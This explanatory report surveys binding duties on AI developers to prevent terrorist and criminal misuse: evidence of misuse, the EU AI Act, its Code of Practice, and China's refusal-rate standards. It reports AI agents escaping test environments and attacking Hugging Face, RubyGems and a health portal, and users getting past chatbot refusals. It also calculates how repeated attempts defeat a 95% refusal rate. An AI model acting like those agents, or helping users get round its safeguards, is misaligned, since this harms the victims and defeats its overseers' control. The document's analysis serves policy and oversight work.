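# Binding obligations on AI developers to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals

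## Background: how AI is misused and what a duty to prevent it can demand

Binding obligations to prevent misuse are legal duties on AI developers to take steps against the use of their systems for crime and terrorism. For most of the technology's history, such steps have been voluntary. Developers trained chatbots to refuse requests for help with bombs, closed the accounts of people they caught running scams, and published policies on both, but in most places no law stopped them from loosening these measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. The report noted that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write some of the practices into law.

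The case for going further depends on how much terrorists and criminals gain from AI and whether a developer can stop them. Both points are disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without a few terms.

### Terms

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to commit or prepare a crime or an attack. A fraudster who has a chatbot write love letters to forty victims at once is misusing it. A chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine also does harm, but this is not misuse because nobody intended it.

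A safeguard is any measure that stops, limits or detects misuse. The most familiar is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe. Many developers also run classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that screen inputs, outputs or the main model's internal signals for harmful content. Staff or software may watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and a developer can ask for proof of identity before giving a customer access to sensitive features.

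A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pipe bomb but gives the instructions when the user rewords the request, the reworded request is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, such as biology. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to defeat the safeguards.

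Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could achieve by other available means, such as a search engine. A chatbot provides almost no uplift if it recites instructions that the same person could have found online in ten minutes, but it does provide uplift if it works out why a finished device failed when no website could have. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for the extra harm an attacker does with AI through speed, scale and depth. Under that definition, a thief who could already break into one company and now uses AI to break into fifty has gained considerable uplift without learning anything new. Some of the disagreement about AI and terrorism arises because writers use the term in different senses.

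A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs on computers controlled by its developer or a business partner, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can quickly change the safeguards or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's, publishes it as a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter. The developer can't cut off people who run the model on their own machines, because they don't need an account to use it.

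Laws on misuse mostly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law defines these developers differently, often by the computing power they used in training. Many laws and company policies also single out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because one successful attack could kill so many people.

### What terrorists and criminals have done with AI

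The fullest account of a terrorist group using AI comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The former members said they used tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before attacks, they asked about captured military hardware, faulty weapons and explosive devices. During and after attacks, they asked for tactical advice and explanations of why a raid had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group once sent 200 men and lost 60, and AI then helped it see that 20 were sometimes enough.

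For lawmakers, how Boko Haram organised its use of AI may matter more than any single answer a chatbot gave. Both of the group's main factions had set up AI units that ran accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, questioned the chatbots, and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. Foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The chatbots refused some requests about weapons and attack planning, but interviewees said trained users could get past the refusals.

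These accounts are recollections, and a former fighter may not know why one bomb was more powerful than the last. According to HSToday, Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible, and did not assess whether the same tactics would work against the latest safeguards. The interviews are better evidence of the kind of adversary that safeguards may face. Boko Haram had money, teachers and time, and its members tried again after an AI system refused a request.

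By 1 July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that tracks terrorist use of the internet, had documented more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers mass violence in general, a category broad enough to include the mass shootings in Florida and Canada that raised the question of developers' liability. The death toll may overstate AI's effect, since an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed as many people without it. However, the count of cases omits plotters whose chat histories never became public. For comparison, Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) lists 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 alone, and most attacks and plots there involved lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods.

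Developers see misuse that interviewers and police do not, because it happens on the developers' own machines. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose the most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is. The criminals included suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents (models that carry out a chain of actions with little supervision) did nearly all of the work in that attack.

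A China-based studio committed fraud on a still larger scale. It built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI characters while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 of these characters in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange. A safeguard that judges one message at a time therefore has little evidence of this kind of fraud.

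Weapons work was rarer and less successful. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles, one with an intended range above 2,000 km. The safeguards blocked many requests but let others through. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. The company closed the accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

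The report's five biology cases are harder to classify. They involve working scientists, some in state-backed programmes, whose research on viruses and toxins could help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case the classifiers blocked a bird flu researcher from using the stronger models, so the researcher used the company's weakest ones and got mostly clerical help. In two others, on toxins, the classifier allowed the work by design, because the company had built it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons and the scientists were doing something else. A developer under a duty to prevent misuse would have to decide cases like these, often without knowing the user's intent.

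Anthropic is describing its own product and its own monitoring, and it can only report the accounts it caught. Many of its most striking cases involve spies and military researchers, whom a law about terrorists and criminals would only partly cover. Ordinary abuse is more common. In a separate analysis, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

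In late September 2026, software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking frameworks that attackers combine with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that the tools had increased the speed, scale and persistence of attacks and lowered their cost, but gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

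The FBI followed on 5 December, warning of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, points out that the bureau named no victims or culprits and mentioned no arrests, which leaves outsiders unable to judge the size of the problem. Still, two agencies with access to incident reports described the same trend over the same months, so the rise itself is fairly safe to accept.

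### How much AI adds

None of this proves that AI has made terrorists much more dangerous. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), of Coventry University's Protective Security Lab, argue that so far it has made them somewhat more efficient. They start from the idea of an affordance, meaning what a tool lets a particular user do, whatever its designer intended. Their example is the Memopark, a cheap Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that it also made a reliable bomb timer. They argue that terrorists innovate like this all the time, but with things that are cheap, dependable and close at hand, and seldom at the frontier of knowledge.

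Glazzard and colleagues then assess how AI helps with each terrorist activity. It clearly speeds up propaganda, though readers' attention is limited and everyone else can now produce more material too. It also speeds up research on targets, mostly by making better use of information that was already online. They find many scenarios in which AI contributes to new weapons, but little evidence of a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a novel attack. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a serious operational capability, which suggests that the obstacles were skill and manufacture. Overstating the danger also does harm. Glazzard and colleagues recall that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction strengthened the case for invading Iraq in 2003, and they warn that money spent on countering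 AI-enabled terrorism is taken from other counterterrorism work.

Others reach similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, forecasts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Experts told the broadcaster DW that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find bomb-making information elsewhere on the internet.

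The interviews from Nigeria contradict one point supporting the sceptical case. Glazzard and colleagues cite the scholar Thomas Hegghammer's unpublished observation that jihadists appear not to be using generative AI at present, and they suspect that movements which prize religious authority will distrust a machine. But a former Boko Haram commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." The interviews are more consistent with the sceptics' central claim, because everything the former members described (stronger explosives, smaller raiding parties, quicker repairs) is an improvement on what the group already did.

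But making criminals more efficient can itself get people killed, and in some fields it accounts for most of the harm. A fraudster who reaches 25,000 people in two weeks doesn't need a new kind of fraud. For cybercrime and scams, uplift in the broad sense is enough to justify imposing some duty on developers, and there is already good evidence of it. For CBRN weapons, the worry is instead that AI might give an unskilled person an ability they could not otherwise get, and the best public test found little sign of this.

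In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, each participant worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no instruction apart from safety and AI training. They had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

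The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Uplift, expressed as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, slightly worse than no help. With nine successes in total, this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them.

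The secondary results weakly suggest that AI helped. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no effect. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and the group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In DNA assembly, however, the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

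In summer 2025, chatbots gave beginners modest help with lab work but probably did not determine whether they succeeded in producing a virus. This is reassuring about the models and users in the trial, but it is weaker evidence about December 2026, because the trial ended in August 2025 and developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones. The classifiers were also off during the trial, so it measured how much the models could teach without testing whether safeguards would make them refuse.

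Anthropic judges that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it cannot give the same assurance for its current models. Concerns about novices arose earlier. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to a novice seeking a biological weapon. A law on CBRN misuse would therefore guard against an event that has not happened and whose probability nobody can state with much confidence. Governments guard against such risks in other fields, but they have reason to look closely at what the law would protect against.

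### Duties of conduct and duties of result

A legislature can impose a duty of conduct or a duty of result on AI developers. Under a duty of conduct, the developer must take stated or reasonable steps, and if it takes them it has obeyed the law even if harm follows. Under a duty of result, the developer must prevent a specified harm and is in breach if that harm occurs, however careful the developer was. Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries have long drawn this distinction in ordinary contracts. A surgeon owes the patient competent treatment but does not promise a cure, while a haulier who agrees to deliver a crate has to deliver it.

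Applied to AI, a duty of conduct might require developers to test each model for its ability to help with biological weapons, install proportionate safeguards, watch for abuse and report serious incidents. A duty of result might require that no user obtain such help. This second duty is short, does not require a regulator to know which safeguards work, and leaves the choice of method to the engineers who know the system best. But compliance would depend on the actions of users who are trying hard to get that help. A developer that took the wording literally could be certain of complying only by withholding the model, which would also deny it to vaccine researchers.

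Banking law shows how the gentler kind of duty works. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to run a programme against money laundering, with internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Banks must also check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. The Act does not require banks to stop all dirty money, so a well-run bank has generally broken no duty if a launderer gets through with excellent false papers.

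However, running a programme badly is itself a breach, and the penalties can be large. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had knowingly let its programme deteriorate until the large majority of its transactions by value went through without automated monitoring. Prosecutors could show this from the bank's own records, without having to argue that a perfect programme would have caught every criminal.

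The parts of anti-money-laundering rules have fairly close counterparts in AI. Customer checks correspond to identity checks on users, transaction monitoring to classifiers and account monitoring, and suspicious-activity reports to incident reports. The comparison fails in two ways. A bank sees every payment it processes, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't see how the model is used once it is on someone else's computer. And the harm from laundering depends on its total volume, so a programme that stops most laundering prevents most of the harm. The same is roughly true of scams, but not of biological weapons, where one request that gets through could matter more than a million that are blocked.

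A company can satisfy a duty of conduct on paper, by adopting policies and training staff, while its filter catches little. Legislators can address this by tying the duty to something measurable, such as a level of resistance that safeguards must show under red-teaming before release. They can also impose duties of result for things the developer controls, such as filing an incident report within a fixed number of days. Most workable laws will probably mix the two kinds, so a reader of any particular statute should check which kind a phrase like "prevent misuse" imposes.

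Three questions remain about a binding legal duty to prevent misuse. Can the law require safeguards at all, and from which developers? How well do those safeguards hold against a user as determined as the men in Boko Haram's AI units? What assurance can anyone give that a system is safe from misuse? A developer might answer the last question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable in a stated use. A safety case does not guarantee that nobody will ever get past the safeguards.

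## Duties already in force in the European Union and China

The European Union and China already legally require safeguards against misuse. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to find and reduce large-scale risks, but lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. In China, a company must show that its chatbot refuses at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions before offering it to the public. Neither approach deals very well with a terrorist planning an ordinary attack.

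### Which models EU law covers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act regulates AI by its use, such as hiring or policing. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and reserved the heaviest duties for models "with systemic risk".

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a model reaches the threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

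The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, lists grounds for doing so, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users and the tools the model can access. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by alerting the Commission if a simple majority of the panel agrees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

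Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows the figure before testing the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. As engineers learn to use computation more efficiently, a new model can fall below the threshold yet outperform an older one above it. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that the threshold is under review.

Any developer that places a model on the EU market owes these duties, even if it is based in San Francisco or Hangzhou. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

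### The four duties in Article 55

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk (in practice, usually its developer).

The developer must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming), and must document the tests. According to the passage of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, the evaluations should take place above all before the model first goes on the market. The article sets no minimum score for the model.

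It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. The reference to use covers misuse by terrorists and criminals, though the article never mentions them. The article does not specify how much the risks must be reduced.

The developer must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report should also cover possible corrective measures.

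Lastly, the developer must adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. This matters for misuse because a thief who copies the model's file can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

These are all duties of conduct, so a developer does not break Article 55 merely because a criminal got past its safeguards. But phrases such as "adequate" and "state of the art" arguably give engineers little idea of what to build.

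### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into work

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to supply the missing detail. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt observe in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, whereas the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. Most of the specific measures against misuse by terrorists and criminals are therefore in a voluntary document.

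A company that signs the Code's safety chapter has to consider four risks for every covered model: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The CBRN and cyber categories are about misuse, and both depend on whether the model makes an attack significantly easier to carry out or more damaging, which is close to uplift. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people. It might cover an industrial romance scam like the one Anthropic found, though the drafters seem to have been thinking more of propaganda and elections. Developers must also look for other systemic risks that their model may create.

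The developer then writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model's abilities, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk exceeds limits the developer set earlier, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. The model may go on sale only once the risk is acceptable.

The developer writes those limits itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes them as measurable tiers, at least one of which the developer's models have not yet reached. A company might define its next tier for biology as "gives a novice meaningful help in making a known pathogen". It would also describe the tests that show whether a model has reached that tier and the safeguards such a model would need. The company must leave a safety margin because tests can miss abilities, new abilities can appear after the tests, and users may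 get around the safeguards.

When companies set their own limits, a cautious company and a reckless one could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions, and each justify its decision with its own written criteria. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such wide discretion, along with industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the constraints.

The Code limits this freedom in two ways. Developers must set their criteria in advance and give the AI Office an unredacted copy, which makes it harder to relax the limit quietly when a lucrative model crosses it. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also says that suitable measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer whose filters are much worse than its competitors' would struggle to justify them under this standard. The standard rises as the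 best companies improve, but it remains low if no company has a good defence.

The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and attacks that retrain the model. How robust they must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The Code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. It sets no maximum success rate for attackers and no minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand expert testing. Such a number would be easier to enforce, but it could go out of date in months and would mean different things for a chatbot and for a model that writes software unsupervised.

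Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar enough to one already found safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the signatory must monitor how people use the model and give enough outside evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards. It also promises not to retaliate against researchers who probe the model in good faith. This promise has some value in preventing misuse, since researchers who look for jailbreaks may otherwise risk losing their accounts.

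### Signing and refusing to sign

Article 55 is binding whether or not a developer signs the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. As of January 2026, Meta had refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with the law. A company that has not signed must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission has indicated that it will mostly check whether signatories keep their commitments and will give them "increased trust", so other companies can probably expect more questions.

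Article 55 attaches a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming the company has obeyed the law, to European harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, companies "may rely on" the Code, which is weaker protection. The Commission could still find a signatory's safeguards inadequate. Some accounts overstate the Code's benefit, including Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that complying with it provides a presumption of conformity.

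### Ordinary attack planning

Most terrorist attacks don't involve nerve agents or sophisticated hacking. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk determines whether Article 55 obliges developers to guard against requests like those Boko Haram's fighters made about explosives and raids.

A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to, for example, public health, safety or public security. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. A European Commission question-and-answer page describes it as a risk of "large-scale harm" from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact.

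Advice on ambushing a patrol clearly affects public security, but it probably doesn't meet the rest of the definition. Smaller and older models can give much the same advice, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The harm from one better-planned ambush, however terrible, is also local. The Code's four named risks don't include conventional explosives, so a developer has no automatic duty to consider them.

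The narrower reading fits the definition better, though no court has ruled on it. A broader reading is arguable, because the Code requires developers to look beyond the four named risks, and if a frontier model gave hundreds of small groups competent military advice, the combined effect might well count as large-scale harm. Under the narrower reading, a developer could plausibly comply with Article 55 while doing little to stop its chatbot from explaining how to make pipe bombs. Most large developers train their models to refuse such requests anyway, but this protection is largely voluntary.

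Cybercrime raises a similar difficulty. The Code's cyber category concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A developer that considered only those could miss the faster, cheaper versions of familiar attacks that Britain's NCSC has described.

Other EU law does not fill the gap. A 2021 regulation requires hosting services to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, but it covers material that users spread to the public, not a chatbot's private answer to one person.

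### The Commission's powers and their use so far

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of these duties. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets them out by article:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through experts, and demand access to it |
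| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. A developer that hides a weak filter therefore risks a fine even if the filter itself might have met the rules. Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

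For a company with annual sales of €40 billion, 3% is €1.2 billion. Losing the European market could cost it much more.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how labs prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access labs give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, which bears most directly on misuse. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.

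Most public attention has gone to a different kind of harm, failures of control in which no terrorist or criminal gives the orders. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations while the companies were testing them. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

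Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. It exempts models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, and some lawyers argue that this puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority. The dispute matters less for misuse, because terrorists and criminals mostly use models that are already on the market.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which include how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. By early December,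 the Commission had not announced any fines under these rules or withdrawn any models.

Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, so the lack of penalties is not yet evidence of weakness. Staffing may be a more lasting problem. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that 40 people at the AI Office worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They have to check the work of companies with far larger research teams, and the open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission can get outside help. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

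### What counts as a serious incident

A regulator this small depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that companies may be required to report less than lawmakers intended.

The Act calls an incident serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
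- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as medical devices, and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models.

The institute's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of them in the attack. Read literally, the Act may not have required a report, because nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" in this context appears to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any.

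The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice contains similar wording. Signatories must report such a breach within five days, a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a death within ten. The institute finds the broader reading persuasive, but neither document binds a court. It is also unclear whether a breach "related to the model" includes an attack by the model on somebody else. The institute thinks it does, partly because the guidelines mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment.

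OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not one from May 2026, in which its agents flooded the public software repository RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this, which is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI knows why it reported one case and not another.

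The Act generally covers only models on the EU market, which creates another gap for models that developers use only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The incident probably fell within the Act because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. If the agents had all run on unreleased models, OpenAI could have argued that it owed no report.

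The same definition produces odd results for misuse. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and police arrest him before he buys the ingredients. Because nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, the developer may have nothing to report under the Act's wording, even though its safeguards failed to stop the kind of misuse they exist to prevent. But if a man stabs someone to death after asking a chatbot when the street would be busiest, a regulator could argue that the model indirectly contributed. The developer may then have to report the death, even if it had no duty to guard against such ordinary attack planning.

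The institute proposes extending reporting to cases where CBRN risks or the Code's other named risks materialise or materially increase, and to near misses that reveal a greater danger. It would also protect companies that report, as aviation regulators protect pilots who admit mistakes. These changes would cover the nerve-agent case. Someone would also have to decide which of the many jailbreaks users find are worth reporting, because an office with 40 safety staff could not read about all of them.

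### China's pass marks

China, unlike the EU, set numerical standards for refusals by AI services. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published TC260-003, a technical document setting out basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it as the main reference on 1 November 2025 and has the same core tests.

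The provider builds three banks of questions and puts a random sample from each to its model:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

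The third test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. It covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, which a cautious company might otherwise have its chatbot avoid entirely. Article 55 has no equivalent check on overcautious filters.

The "T" in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, Chinese for "recommended". A company may in principle ignore a recommended standard, but registration makes this one compulsory in practice. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it opens to the public. The company files a self-assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials use the standard to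 judge the application and can try the model themselves, so a provider that falls short of the recommended 95% is unlikely to be able to launch lawfully.

The strengths of this system are that a company knows what it has to achieve, an official can repeat the test, and the check comes before the public gets access. Under TC260-003, the provider should also take steps such as suspending the service for a user who enters illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. This instruction on repeated attempts is clearer than anything in Article 55.

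But a high refusal rate on a bank of questions is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined terrorist. The test mostly measures how the model responds to forbidden questions as the company wrote them, not to jailbreaks. The company also chooses the questions, so it can train the model on very similar ones. The documents call for updates to the banks, but new questions help little if they are as straightforward as the old ones.

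The average can also hide a total failure in one area. The bank of questions that a model should refuse covers 17 risks, with a suggested minimum of 20 questions for each. If one risk has just 20 questions out of 500, a random sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. The pass mark allows 15 failures to refuse, so a model could answer every sampled question about that risk and still pass if it refused nearly all the others.

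Chance also affects the score, because the test uses only a sample of questions. A model that would refuse 93% of all such questions has about a one in ten chance of scoring 95% or more on a sample of 300. Even if a model truly refuses 95%, a user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one in twenty chance of success, a user would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests never work and others work every time, but the calculation shows why a high refusal rate may offer little protection against repeated attempts.

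The tests are also limited in subject matter, because the 17 risks cover only discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". Those violations include subversion, separatism and the promotion of terrorism or extremism. Promoting terrorism mainly means propaganda, so a neutral technical question about a detonator would not qualify, though the test might still catch it under a general heading for other illegal content. TC260-003 urges providers to pay attention to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no test for these uses, and none of the three tests measures uplift.

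The registration rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Boko Haram members said they used DeepSeek, among other tools, but the tests a model must pass before it is offered to Chinese users gave people in northeast Nigeria no legal protection.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and adds further conditions, so few models qualify. The duties resemble those in Article 55, but the penalties are much smaller. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), less than a large developer would lose from the bad publicity,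 and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

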